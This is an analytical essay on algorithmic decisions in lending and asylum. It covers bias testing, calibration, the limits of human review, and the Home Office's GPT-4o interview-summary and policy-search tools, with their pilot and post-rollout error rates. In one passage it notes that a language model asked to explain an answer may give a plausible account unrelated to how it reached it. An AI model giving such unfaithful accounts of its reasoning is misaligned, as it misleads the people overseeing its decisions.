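Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein make a different argument in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018): software makes bias easier to prove. Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and she suspects it was because of her sex. The loan officer says it was her short credit history. He may be lying, or he may believe it and be wrong about his own motives. Nobody can test him by giving him the same file with a man's name on it, because he would remember the first one.

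An investigator can change one fact about an applicant, run the scoring model again and compare the results. She can also examine how the bank built the model, because each choice about the outcome it predicts, the past cases it learns from and the facts it uses can leave a record. She would learn much less from reading the code alone. The four authors say the benefit depends on the law making organisations keep these records and hand them over.

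Changing one fact isn't always enough to reveal bias. If the model doesn't use an applicant's sex but does use occupation and employment gaps, switching the name will change nothing, and women may still do worse. The investigator would have to compare results for whole groups and check whether each input helps to predict repayment. With a model, she can at least do that for thousands of files in an afternoon.

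Tests of facial recognition show that bias in an algorithm can be measured. *Immigrants vs. Artificial Intelligence* (Guirguis, 2026), which argues against leaving asylum decisions to AI, cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that some algorithms were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Black and Asian faces than white ones. This is a good reason not to use those algorithms at a border. But the testers could measure the fault because they knew who was in the photographs, and they can repeat the test when a vendor claims to have fixed it.

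A model can also help to check decisions made by people. In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, Dunn, Sagun, Şirin and colleagues used machine learning to predict how judges would rule, and treated accurate predictions as a sign of possible injustice. If forecasts made early in a case are usually right, the hearing may have contributed little to the outcome. A court could use such forecasts to select decisions for review while leaving every decision to a judge.

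The argument applies less well to language models. An investigator can run one a hundred times on the same transcript and count the refusals, which she could never do with a caseworker. But if she asks the model to explain its answer, it may give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached that answer, which is the same problem she had with the loan officer.

### A right to a well-calibrated machine

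In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a legal right to have a person make a decision: that people are more accurate, that applicants need a person in order to take part and receive reasons, that machines fail to treat people as individuals, and that automated decisions harm the rest of society. He concludes that none of these supports a general right. A human reviewer may make an accurate system worse, and people may invent the reasons they give for their decisions.

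Huq would instead give people an enforceable "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about ninety of every hundred borrowers it gives a 90% chance of repaying do repay. Huq's right is also meant to deal with due process, privacy and discrimination. Under such a right, a successful challenge to a faulty model could help everyone it had scored, while an ordinary appeal usually helps only the person who brings it.

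The wider version matters because calibration alone is not enough. If 90% of all borrowers repay, a model that gives everybody a 90% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated but useless. A good model must also tell safer borrowers from riskier ones. Testing either quality requires finding out what happened to the people the model scored.

### When nobody learns the right answer

Lenders find out only part of this. Say a bank approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 630 of them repay. It knows that 90% of its approvals were right, but not how many of the other 300 applicants would have repaid. If the model underrates recent immigrants, the bank refuses them and has no record of the error, because it never sees whether they would have repaid.

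The loan-officer experiment has the same weakness. It counted an application as bad if the original bank had refused it, so an officer who spotted a good borrower the bank had missed was marked wrong. This makes the officers' measured accuracy of about 65% hard to interpret, but it doesn't undermine the finding about the order of cases, because the order was random.

A bank can get the missing information by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. With the figures used earlier, a gain of £400 on a good loan and a loss of £4,000 on a bad one, a hundred such loans would cost the bank £48,000 if eighty of the borrowers repaid. A large bank could afford that. Researchers can sometimes get similar information for free. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues did so in a study of bail, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used the defendants whom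 lenient judges released to learn about those whom stricter judges would have jailed.

Neither method would work for asylum, because granting a claim removes the danger the decision was meant to assess. If the woman from Kent spends the next twenty years safely in Leeds, nobody learns whether the police at home would have arrested her. So granting extra claims at random wouldn't show the Home Office who was a refugee. The evidence could come only from people it sends back, and no decent government would send people back as an experiment.

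Governments could track what happens to the people they remove, but they rarely do. Human Rights Watch, in *Deported to Danger* (2020), identified 138 Salvadorans who were killed after the United States deported them. These deaths show how serious a mistaken return can be, but they don't provide an error rate, because not all of those killed had claimed asylum, some may have died for reasons the Refugee Convention doesn't cover, and there's no way to know how many deaths went unrecorded. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't tell whether any particular asylum decision in their data was correct.

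Developers who want to train an asylum model are therefore likely to fall back on past decisions. An invented example shows what can go wrong. Of 1,000 claimants, 600 tell their stories in order and 400 muddle their dates. In this example, muddled dates have no bearing on whether someone is a refugee, so half of each group are refugees, 500 people in all.

Officials distrust muddled dates. They accept 480 of the orderly accounts, including 270 from refugees, and only 80 of the muddled ones. They do ask some good follow-up questions, though, so 70 of those 80 are refugees. A model then learns from these decisions, with the order of the dates as its only input. Since officials accepted most orderly accounts and refused most muddled ones, it accepts every orderly account and refuses every muddled one. Given 1,000 new claimants just like the first, the results are:

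| | Officials | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees accepted | 340 | 300 |
| Refugees refused | 160 | 200 |
| Others accepted | 220 | 300 |
| Others refused | 280 | 200 |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 50% |

The model is perfectly consistent and predicts 80% of the officials' decisions, but it is no better than chance at recognising refugees. It applies the officials' prejudice as a rule, without the benefit of their questions.

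If officials make different mistakes from one another, because one is tired and another has just granted two claims, a model that learns what they usually do can cancel out many of those mistakes and could be more accurate than they are. Lewis Goldberg found something like this in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), where simple formulas fitted to clinical psychologists' judgements were generally more accurate than the psychologists. Goldberg could check the judgements against the patients' actual diagnoses, but in asylum cases nobody can easily tell whether a model has removed officials' random errors or preserved the ones they share.

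The choice of years would matter too. A model trained on American decisions from 2023 would learn from judges who granted almost half of claims, and one trained on decisions from early 2026 from judges who granted fewer than one in ten. The law and the mix of claimants changed in between, so some of the fall may have been justified, but we can't tell how much from the decisions alone. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Refugee Status Determination?* describes AI as promising for standardising decisions and corroborating facts. It also warns that easier corroboration could shift the burden of proof onto claimants and make officials less willing to believe anything a machine couldn't confirm.

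The case for algorithms is stronger for narrower tasks. A reader can compare a summary with the transcript, and a second interpreter can check a translation. An agency could therefore compare the error rates of software and staff on these tasks without knowing who is really a refugee.

### Who gets to look

Even a model that investigators could test quickly is no easier to check than a caseworker if its owner denies them access. Companies often say their methods are trade secrets. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted this argument in 2014, ruling that SCHUFA did not have to reveal its scoring formula to a woman who wanted to know how it had rated her. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a judge consider a risk score at sentencing even though the company behind it would not disclose how it weighed the defendant's answers.

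Agencies have their own reason for secrecy, which is that applicants who know what a system looks for may tailor their stories to it. This is a reasonable concern, since a fraud detector whose warning signs are public won't catch many competent fraudsters. But the argument by Kleinberg and his co-authors doesn't require models to be public. A court or an independent auditor could test a model in private and publish its error rates.

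Even then, an applicant would depend on someone else to run the test. If she thinks her claim was refused because an arrest was misdated, the useful test would be to correct the date and run her file again. Only the agency or its supplier can do that, and she is accusing them of a mistake.

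## Two middle positions: keep a human in charge, or reform the institution

An official who noticed the misdated arrest could correct it and decide the claim again. With such cases in mind, many governments have settled on a compromise in which software assists and a person decides. Chatham House, a London policy institute, reports that Australian officials have said publicly that a human makes the final determination even where AI informs it. British officials have said in evidence that immigration risk profiling keeps a human in the loop. Many lenders use a looser version, in which a model decides ordinary applications and an underwriter decides the unusual ones.

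Other people think the argument about software overlooks an earlier problem. They say that targets, caseloads and government policy wear away officials' empathy, and would do so even in an office that used only paper files. If they are right, a human reviewer working under the same pressures won't be much of a safeguard.

### What the file leaves out

The best argument for keeping a person in charge is that she may know something that isn't in the data. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts whether a certain professor will go to the cinema on a given night. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, however accurate it usually is.

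Nobody can list in advance every fact that might matter. An asylum interviewer may see a claimant count on her fingers as she converts a date from another calendar. An underwriter may read a letter explaining that an applicant's income halved because she was on maternity leave, and that she went back to work last week. A language model could now read the letter too, so the human advantage is shrinking, but a model still can't use observations that nobody recorded.

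Bovens and Zouridis (2002) give an example from the Netherlands in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*. The public prosecutor used to be able to reduce a speeding fine if the driver could prove that a traffic sign had been missing. In 1990 the government moved these cases out of criminal law and into a largely automated system with fixed fines, and the law stopped allowing such reductions.

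But officials may also notice things that shouldn't influence the decision. When Dutch officials awarded student grants by hand, they gave some women less money because women could sew their own clothes. Bovens and Zouridis also describe a head of department who saw students arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for his own education. He had information that wasn't in the file, but he may have misread it, since the car could have been borrowed.

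### When a second look helps

A reviewer who corrects some of a machine's mistakes will also spoil some of its correct answers. Suppose that there are only two possible outcomes, such as grant or refuse, and that the machine is right with probability a. The reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and wrongly changes a share w of its correct outputs. The error rates are then:

Without review: 1 − a

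With review: (1 − c)(1 − a) + w·a

Review reduces errors only if c(1 − a) is greater than w·a.

For example, if a machine gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, a is 0.9. If the reviewer catches 30% of the 100 errors, she fixes 30 cases. But if she also overrides 5% of the 900 correct outputs, she creates 45 new errors, and the total rises from 100 to 115. To break even, she would have to keep w, the share of correct outputs she overrides, down to about 3.3%.

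The break-even point gets stricter as the machine improves. If the machine were right 99% of the time and the reviewer still caught 30% of its errors, she could spoil only about 0.3% of its correct outputs before making the results worse overall. If it were right 70% of the time, she could spoil almost 13%. In either case, more than half of her overrides must be right for her to improve on the machine. In the example, only 30 of her 75 overrides were right.

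This assumes that all mistakes are equally bad, which is false in lending. In the earlier example, the bank earns £400 on a good loan and loses £4,000 on a bad one. If the reviewer's 30 corrections all stop bad loans and her 45 new mistakes all turn away good customers, she saves the bank £120,000 and costs it £18,000, so she is well worth having despite the extra errors. If her corrections instead all save good customers from rejection and her mistakes all let bad loans through, the bank gains £12,000 and loses £180,000.

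The two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad in asylum either. Chatham House notes that Canadian and Australian immigration authorities have explored automating only positive or neutral decisions when sorting visa applications, which would leave the unfavourable ones to people. However, the formula is hard to apply to refugee claims. Researchers have measured overrides in other fields, but a ministry can't calculate a, c or w if it can't tell which claimants were refugees.

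Partial automation may be worse than either extreme. Bovens and Zouridis cite research from 2000 by Marga Groothuis and Jörgen Svensson, who found that decisions were legally much better when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the system covered only part of the task, because officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis conclude that an official working through a screen may be only "the third-best option", presumably behind both full automation and officials with more freedom. The research is old and concerned rule-based software, so we can't infer from it how a caseworker would treat a language model's summary. But it is a reason to doubt that dividing the work between people and software will combine the strengths of both.

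Chatham House points out that a reviewer also needs information that did not come from the AI. It doubts that asylum systems can rely on a human in the loop, because many are underfunded, give staff too little training and put them under political pressure.

### Blame without control

A reviewer who fixes few mistakes might still be worth having if applicants could hold her responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish thinks this can be very unfair to the reviewer, as she explains in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish calls people moral crumple zones when they take the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

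One of her examples is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over if needed. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that he wouldn't rule out charges against the driver. The preliminary official investigation later found that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking whenever it was driving. But prosecutors never charged Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

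The driver bore some blame, since she had been looking down shortly before the crash, but Elish argues that the job itself was badly designed. People are poor at watching a machine that nearly always works and then taking over in an emergency, so a company that gives someone this job can expect them to fail at it sometimes.

The caseworker who relied on a faulty summary could end up in a similar position. If her targets left no time to read the whole transcript, she could not properly check the summary, even though she had the authority to reject it and her name is on the refusal.

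Defenders of human review can reply that this is a reason to give the reviewer the time she needs, not to remove her. Elish doesn't oppose automation either, and says it has made flying much safer. As a counterexample to her own argument, she cites the Therac-25 radiation machine, where the manufacturer was blamed rather than the technicians. The technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and months of inquiry had traced it to the manufacturer before the press heard of the accidents. She expects moral crumple zones mainly after well-publicised accidents, when people look for someone to blame before the facts are known.

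A wrongful refusal of asylum is rarely like that. It seldom makes the news, most people never learn the caseworker's name, and the Home Office has to defend the decision on appeal. Elish was also writing about public perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, and none of her main cases concerned a government office. Her theory is therefore of little use for predicting who will answer to the applicant, though it may describe what happens to staff inside the office. Managers can blame officials just as easily as officials can blame the computer, which was Nissenbaum's concern.

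### Too many people and too little time

A manager can also blame staff for failing at an impossible job when no machine is involved. Michael Lipsky, in *Street-level Bureaucracy* (1980), studied public employees who deal directly with citizens and have considerable discretion, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. He contrasted them with a drill sergeant, who can make soldiers march in step without knowing anything about them. A welfare worker has to respond to each person's circumstances but has far too many people to see, which Lipsky called a "built-in contradiction" in the work.

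Officials cope by inventing routines. They sort people into types, ask the same questions and save their attention for a few cases. Lipsky argued that these habits in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature intended. On this account, an official who stops listening may have cared a great deal at first but found she couldn't do the job that way.

The British asylum system has recently provided plenty of evidence for this view. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), published in June, examined why the quality of decisions had fallen. Inspectors working for John Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, surveyed staff, visited offices and read 102 case files.

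The Home Office had been under pressure to clear a huge backlog. It recruited more than 800 caseworkers in 2023 without testing them for the skills the job required or properly warning them that they would hear traumatic testimony every day. In the same year it introduced a two-hour interview. More than three-quarters of the caseworkers surveyed disagreed that this was enough time to explore a claim. Inspectors found interviewers asking applicants to limit their answers, which is hard to reconcile with the official advice to smile and nod. (The Home Office told Tuckett that since November 2024 interviewers have been able to take up to three hours where necessary.)

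Of the 252 caseworkers who answered a question about their senior managers' priorities, 211 (83.73%) said quantity and five said quality. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to reply, but many of their colleagues were unhappy enough to leave. Between April 2024 and May 2025, 882 caseworkers left, an annual attrition rate of 42.2%. They typically left after about 11 months, which gave them little time to learn how to interview survivors of torture. The Home Office pointed out that attrition had been even higher in 2021, which suggests that the problem is an old one.

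Most alarmingly, the Home Office's own Chief Casework Team sampled 47 of 348 granted claims and found that 37 did not contain enough evidence for a decision. Tuckett says these 37 grants were therefore likely to be incorrect, but he also calls the exercise limited. Some of the 37 people may well have been refugees whose interviewers failed to ask the right questions. The sample was also small, and because it covered only grants, it can't be used to estimate how many refugees the Home Office refused.

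Routine checks in the year to October 2025 rated 54% of decisions satisfactory, 40% unsatisfactory but with the correct outcome, and 6% wrong. The cases or the standards probably differed greatly between the two exercises, since one found an error rate near 79% and the other 6%. Some offices weren't carrying out the second-level checks meant to test the routine assessments, so the 6% may be too low. Neither number is a reliable estimate of how often the Home Office gets asylum claims wrong.

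There is better evidence that interviews had deteriorated. In its 2021 inspection, when interviews had no time limit, Tuckett's office found that only 2.1% needed a further interview. Between October 2024 and June 2025 the figure was 17.74%. The rules on further interviews had changed, so not all of the rise reflects worse interviewing. But inspectors found that poor practice in the original interview had caused up to 75% of one category of further interviews in February 2025.

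AI can't explain much of this, since the inspectors described its use in asylum casework as still in its infancy. But many caseworkers relied on semi-scripted interview guides, which resembled a simple program. More than 80% of those surveyed found such guides helpful, especially because they made up for gaps in training. Inspectors heard that interviewers who used them risked not listening to applicants, and the case files suggested that this was happening. If an interviewer reads out the next question regardless of the last answer, having a human in the loop gives the applicant little more than a form would.

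The survey shows low morale and pressure to produce decisions. None of this measures empathy directly, but it's reasonable to infer that people in those conditions find it harder to attend to a stranger's story. Senior managers tended to attribute the problems to caseworkers' lack of skills, although the Home Office had hired many caseworkers without checking for those skills. That looks a lot like Elish's moral crumple zone, in which blaming people protects the technology, except that hardly any technology was involved here.

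### Discretion moves to the designers

Lipsky's account gives discretion to the official who meets the applicant. Bovens and Zouridis found that in some Dutch agencies it had moved to the people who designed the computer systems. In the old student-grants office, officials knew many of the students and sometimes phoned to ask how they were getting on. By the early 1980s, a computer proposed each decision, and officials who were still formally responsible "merely pressed a button" to accept it. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms and the computer decided without them. By the late 1990s, students increasingly entered the information themselves.

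The discretion remained, because somebody still had to turn the law into a program, choosing definitions and interpreting vague terms. The designers of the student-grants system, for example, had to decide how to treat travel expenses, and a court later rejected their interpretation. A designer's misreading, unlike a caseworker's, affects every case the rule covers.

Two of the same researchers and a colleague returned to the subject in *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020). By then a computer was deciding about 90% of the 11 million income-tax returns the Dutch tax authority received each year. They thought automation had made it harder to empathise with hard cases, but had also made these agencies more efficient and, in many respects, more equitable, because individual officials' prejudices no longer affected who got a benefit. If the old grants office also paid women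 less, its friendly phone calls would be a poor reason to bring it back.

If discretion has moved away from clerks, reforms have to target whoever holds it now. Training a clerk to be more understanding won't help a student if the clerk can't change the computer's decision. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliament to check how agencies translated laws into software, and agencies to publish their decision rules. They also proposed hardship clauses to let officials depart from the rules when the result was plainly unjust.

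Their account fits some decisions much better than others. They limited it to large agencies that apply detailed rules to thousands of similar cases, and noted that if–then laws are the easiest to automate. A bank with a fixed credit-score cut-off is much like the Dutch grants office. Refugee status still depends on phrases such as "well-founded fear", so an asylum caseworker has discretion that system designers have not yet taken over, though she may not have time to use it.

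### Whether software makes targets easier to impose

Critics of automation can accept nearly everything Lipsky and Tuckett say about overworked officials and still object that the software gives managers a better way to impose the same pressures.

Bovens and Zouridis observed that automation spreads, because automating one step of a procedure forces an agency to standardise the steps before it. For example, a program that writes decision letters needs cases sorted into categories, so officials must collect the facts that fit those categories. By 2020, Zouridis and colleagues were reporting that managers in highly automated agencies checked "production" only quantitatively.

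Managers can also use the time that software saves to demand more decisions. For example, a caseworker who has 36 hours a week and spends nine hours on each claim can decide four. If a summarising tool saved her an hour per claim, she could use the four spare hours to ask better questions and check the summaries. Or her manager could raise the target to four and a half claims a week, which would leave her as rushed as before and dependent on the tool to keep up. The second outcome is plausible, because Home Office managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the core offices was meeting its target for quality.

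Software can also make a change of policy harder for officials to resist. Since 2013, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has used a computerised risk assessment to help decide whether to detain people awaiting immigration hearings. Chatham House cites researchers who found that, under several administrations, the agency had changed the tool's variables and weights to suit current policy. This effectively removed the option of recommending against detention. If a government simply ordered officers to stop releasing people, some would probably look for exceptions. Once the tool can't recommend release, an officer who wants to release someone has to override it.

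This is a good reply to anyone who thinks software makes no difference in a badly run institution, but it doesn't show that the software caused the bad policy or that removing it would restore the officer's freedom. Researchers could also discover the change to the American tool, whereas a manager's private spoken instruction might have left no record. The Home Office rushed its interviews with little help from AI, and could presumably use the same tools to give caseworkers more time if ministers wanted that.

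### What remains in dispute

People who hold these positions disagree about four things, including whether the tools change decisions or only speed up those officials would have made anyway. They also disagree about whether reviewers correct enough of the tools' mistakes to make up for the correct answers they wrongly change. The case for keeping a human in charge depends heavily on this second question, at least if the purpose is to reduce errors.

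They also disagree about whether anyone can hold a ministry or bank accountable for a mistake when the designer, supplier, manager and reviewer all contributed to it, and about whether being heard by a person matters apart from the outcome. Researchers can study whether applicants want a human to hear them and how they feel when a machine decides, but they cannot tell from error rates whether a government owes applicants a human hearing.

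## What AI tools have done in asylum and visa decisions

In 2024 the Home Office ran a small experiment with AI tools on live asylum claims. It gave some caseworkers a language model that summarised interviews and others a model that searched for country information, then compared their work with that of colleagues who had neither. This kind of comparison can test whether a tool changes decisions or only speeds them up. The Home Office has since given both tools to all its asylum caseworkers.

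### Two tools for caseworkers

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) condenses the transcript of a substantive interview, which can run to more than 50 pages. The Asylum Policy Search tool (APS) is a chat window that finds and summarises Home Office notes in response to a caseworker's question, such as whether the police in some country protect religious converts. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published by the British digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group on 12 October 2026, says that both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every asylum caseworker has had access to the search tool since July 2025, and the summarisation tool followed in April 2026.

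A mistake in the search tool can affect many claimants from the same country, but it's fairly easy to check because the Home Office publishes its country notes. A mistake in an interview summary is harder to check because nobody outside the Home Office normally sees it, though it affects only one person.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes the pilots, which took place in four offices chosen because they were available.

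| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey responses analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

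Caseworkers with summaries spent 32% less time reviewing transcripts, which implies that they took about 49 minutes, compared with about 72 for colleagues without them. The search tool saved around 12 minutes before the interview and 25 when the caseworker wrote the decision. The pilots involved different people in different offices, and nobody measured how much time one caseworker would save with both tools, so adding the two results together doesn't show that AI saves an hour per claim.

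The 37-minute figure is better supported than the 23-minute one, because the groups in that pilot were closer in size and had a similar mix of nationalities and types of claim. The comparison group for the summaries had only 15 people, so a few slow readers could account for a good part of the 23 minutes. Participants in both pilots logged their own cases and knew whether they had the new tool.

During the pilot, a technical specialist checked each summary for accuracy before a caseworker saw it. The published saving of 23 minutes covers only caseworkers' time and doesn't seem to include these checks, so the Home Office as a whole may have saved much less time, or none.

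### The summaries that nobody used

The specialists found that 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete. They removed these, and caseworkers handled the claims in the usual way. Reviewers later checked a sample of decisions from both groups and found that a similar proportion in each met the required standard. The Home Office concluded that the tool had made decisions neither better nor worse.

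That conclusion covers only summaries that had already passed an inspection. No caseworker in the pilot received one of the 9% that failed, so the pilot doesn't show what a caseworker would do with one. This is the most important thing to find out, because the tool's main danger is that it leaves things out.

Even for the summaries that passed, the pilot was too small to rule out a serious effect. The evaluation doesn't include the number of decisions that reviewers checked. A gap of up to 11 percentage points between the groups could easily be due to chance if reviewers checked all 334 cases with the tool and all 95 without it, and about half met the standard, much as in the routine checks described earlier. For the search tool, the equivalent figure is about 9 points.

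The Home Office also looked for differences in outcomes and found no significant ones for the most common nationality among the ACS cases, but said the numbers were too small to test properly for bias against other groups. Caseworkers told interviewers that the summaries had not influenced their decisions. They were presumably sincere, but someone who reads a summary first can't easily tell how the summary affected what she noticed in the transcript.

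Critics have given too much weight to one figure from the same evaluation. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, says that 23% of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries. That appears to be six of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first phase. The second phase drew only six responses, which the evaluators left out. The 5% who lacked confidence in the search tool's accuracy were probably two of 39 people.

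Only 42% of the same 26 people, or about 11, thought the summary contained the right amount of information. Some of the caseworkers interviewed said it saved them little time because it had no references showing where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left these out to keep the pilot simple. The references matter because they would let a caseworker go straight to the woman's own words whenever something looked odd.

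### Caseworkers who used ChatGPT instead

Tuckett's inspectors also found evidence that staff had gone beyond the approved tools and used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. The Home Office was introducing Copilot, Microsoft's general AI assistant, across the department at about the same time as the search tool, but did not permit its use for this work. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases.

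In the inspectors' July 2025 survey of 252 caseworkers, 142 said they had used no AI tool in interviews or decisions, 95 had used the policy search and six had used the summaries. Thirty-eight (15%) said they had used other AI tools. The report doesn't list these, so we can't assume that all 38 broke the rules. But the Home Office had only two approved tools designed for this work, the policy search and the summaries, and the survey listed both separately.

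Caseworkers' unofficial use of chatbots worries me more than the approved tools do. The Home Office can test ACS, change its instructions and count its errors, but it can't do this for a letter that a caseworker drafted with a chatbot, and it may not find out that he used one. Withdrawing the official tools could make unofficial use more common, since caseworkers would still be under pressure to produce decisions.

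Caseworkers' opinions of the tools were mixed. Excluding those who marked the question as not applicable, 72 of 138 agreed that the tools they had used were accurate and relevant, and 21 disagreed. Fewer, 55 of 137, agreed that the tools had helped their productivity, and 38 disagreed. This is weaker support than one would expect for a tool that saves 37 minutes a case. However, the search tool had only just reached every office, and at least 28 people rated the accuracy of AI tools after saying they had never used one, so we can't conclude much from the survey.

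### A duty to read the whole transcript

In March 2026, lawyers at Cloisters and Doughty Street Chambers argued that the Home Office's use of the tools was "likely to be unlawful", The Independent reported in *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful*. Their joint opinion, Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, argues that a caseworker has to consider everything relevant that the claimant said. It's hard to see how a summary saves her time if she also reads the transcript carefully enough to catch any mistake in the summary, so a caseworker who does save time is probably relying on it.

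The dilemma is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a caseworker who interviewed the woman three weeks ago may need only a reminder before going back to the transcript. Pilot users described the summary as a refresher. Someone who already knows the outline of a story can also read it faster without skipping anything. But the caseworker who decides a claim isn't always the one who conducted the interview, and a caseworker new to the claim gets their first impression from the summary.

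The lawyers suggest a tool that would give much of the same help with less risk by labelling the transcript, so that a caseworker could see, for example, which paragraphs describe torture. The tool could still miss a paragraph, but the caseworker would be reading the claimant's own words, as recorded in the transcript.

The government says caseworkers must still read the transcript. In *Asylum*, a written reply to an MP on 28 April, Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, said that caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that routine quality checks cover whether they considered every document the claimant submitted. Alsherif and Deen wrote in June that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original.

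Both statements can be true, because a caseworker can read all 50 pages, as the minister requires, without comparing them with the summary line by line. If she is tired and has already read the summary, she might miss a tentatively worded sentence that contradicts it. The lawyers found no clear guidance requiring her to consider the full material, and no record that would prove she had done so. A log of which documents she opened would help a little, but it would not show how carefully she read them.

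The lawyers concede in their opinion that no evidence is overlooked if caseworkers consider everything. This part of their case therefore depends on what caseworkers do in practice, which nobody has published. The lawyers also say that the Home Office must make adequate enquiries into the tools' accuracy before adopting them, under the public-law rule known as the Tameside duty. Removing the 9% from the pilot and then giving the tool to everyone doesn't look like an adequate enquiry into what effect the 9% would have.

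The lawyers' argument about fairness doesn't depend on caseworkers' habits. A claimant receives the transcript and recording of her interview but not the summary, although she is better placed than anyone to correct it. The Home Office doesn't tell her that the summary exists. In reply to a freedom of information request, it said that the tool was an additional aid and did not replace the full transcript. That might make the summary harmless, but it is a poor reason for keeping it secret. The lawyers add that refusing her the chance to correct the summary would breach data protection law.

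The opinion wrongly says that the pilot judged quality by whether the two groups reached similar outcomes, whereas the evaluation describes a review of the decisions' quality. The opinion is also one side's legal advice, based on published information, and in October Open Rights Group was still citing it rather than a court judgment.

### Error rates since the rollout

The best new evidence comes from two MPs' questions to ministers and from freedom of information requests. Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that Home Office specialists checked 203 interview summaries between April and July 2026, and 22% failed an initial assessment. At a second stage, 30 of 56 failed.

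It isn't clear how the two stages fit together. Open Rights Group gives failure rates of 22% and 15%, and 30 is 15% of 203, not of 56. The specialists may have sent 56 doubtful summaries to a second reviewer, who confirmed that 30 were unfit. If the 56 were instead a fresh sample, more than half of them failed. The Home Office also hasn't explained what counts as a failure, so a summary might fail for misdating an arrest or for something trivial. On any of these readings, the rate is higher than the pilot's 9%.

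Open Rights Group also complains that 203 summaries were only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. That estimate looks high, since by Tuckett's account the whole queue had fallen below 50,000 the previous November. This is the weakest of the group's objections, because if the specialists chose the 203 at random, the true rate of first-stage failures is probably between 16% and 28%, whether the total was 20,000 or 70,000. The more serious problem is that the specialists were only sampling. In the pilot, they read every summary and removed the bad ones, and ministers have said nothing to suggest that anyone does this now.

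The harm therefore depends on how closely caseworkers read the transcripts. If 15% of summaries have a serious fault and caseworkers spot nine out of ten of them, 15 claims in every 1,000 go forward with an uncorrected fault. If they spot only half, 75 do. Some of these claims would have had the same outcome without the fault. There is no published evidence on which of the two figures is closer to the truth.

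The search tool gets less attention. In April, Norris said specialists were still testing it and staff could report errors to a dedicated inbox. By August, according to Electronic Immigration Network, his successor Anna Turley had confirmed that the testing was over. An inbox only collects the errors that caseworkers notice, and a caseworker who doesn't already know the country note is unlikely to notice that the tool left out half of it. Earlier tests may also go out of date. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) points out that Microsoft's cloud service updates and replaces its models, and that small changes to the instructions can alter the output substantially.

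Ministers justified the tools as a way to make decisions faster. Open Rights Group found that the Home Office had made about 42% fewer initial decisions a month since April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. These national figures don't support the claim that AI has sped up the system. They also don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because staff numbers, the mix of claims and the size of the queue could all have changed, and the search tool had been in use for most of the previous year.

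The Home Office has released its data protection impact assessments only in redacted form. As of June it had published no equality impact assessment, and it has no plans for an independent audit. It has also refused, on security grounds, to disclose the prompt (the instructions for what the model should include in a summary). UA.News' *ORG says UK Home Office secretly uses AI*, which relays a Guardian report, says the department regularly evaluates the tools and intends to publish updated results.

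The MPs' questions did produce a limited account, and without them nobody outside the Home Office would know about the 22%. Parliament has acted as a forum in Bovens's terms, but a claimant can't use it to find out what her own summary left out.

### Systems with other jobs

Summaries are a recent addition to immigration software. The systems below are used for other tasks, and they differ in who sees their output and what an applicant can do about it.

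| System | What it puts out | Who sees it | What an applicant can contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| British visa streaming, 2015–2020 | A green, amber or red rating | The visa officer | The refusal, but not a rating she never sees |
| IPIC, Britain | A recommended case or next step | Immigration enforcement staff | The enforcement action |
| Dialect recognition, Germany | Percentages for several dialects | The caseworker, through the asylum file | The report itself, at interview or in court |
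| Visa triage, Canada | A sorting category, and some automatic findings of eligibility | Visa officers | A refusal, which an officer must make |
| Chinook, Canada | Applications in a spreadsheet, with standard wording for refusals | The visa officer | The refusal and its reasons, in the Federal Court |
| Summaries for judges | A digest of documents | The judge | The judgment |

Britain's visa streaming tool set the level of scrutiny for each application based partly on the applicant's nationality. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and Foxglove, which challenged the tool in court, argued that this created a vicious circle, in which the tool's ratings helped produce the evidence that appeared to support them.

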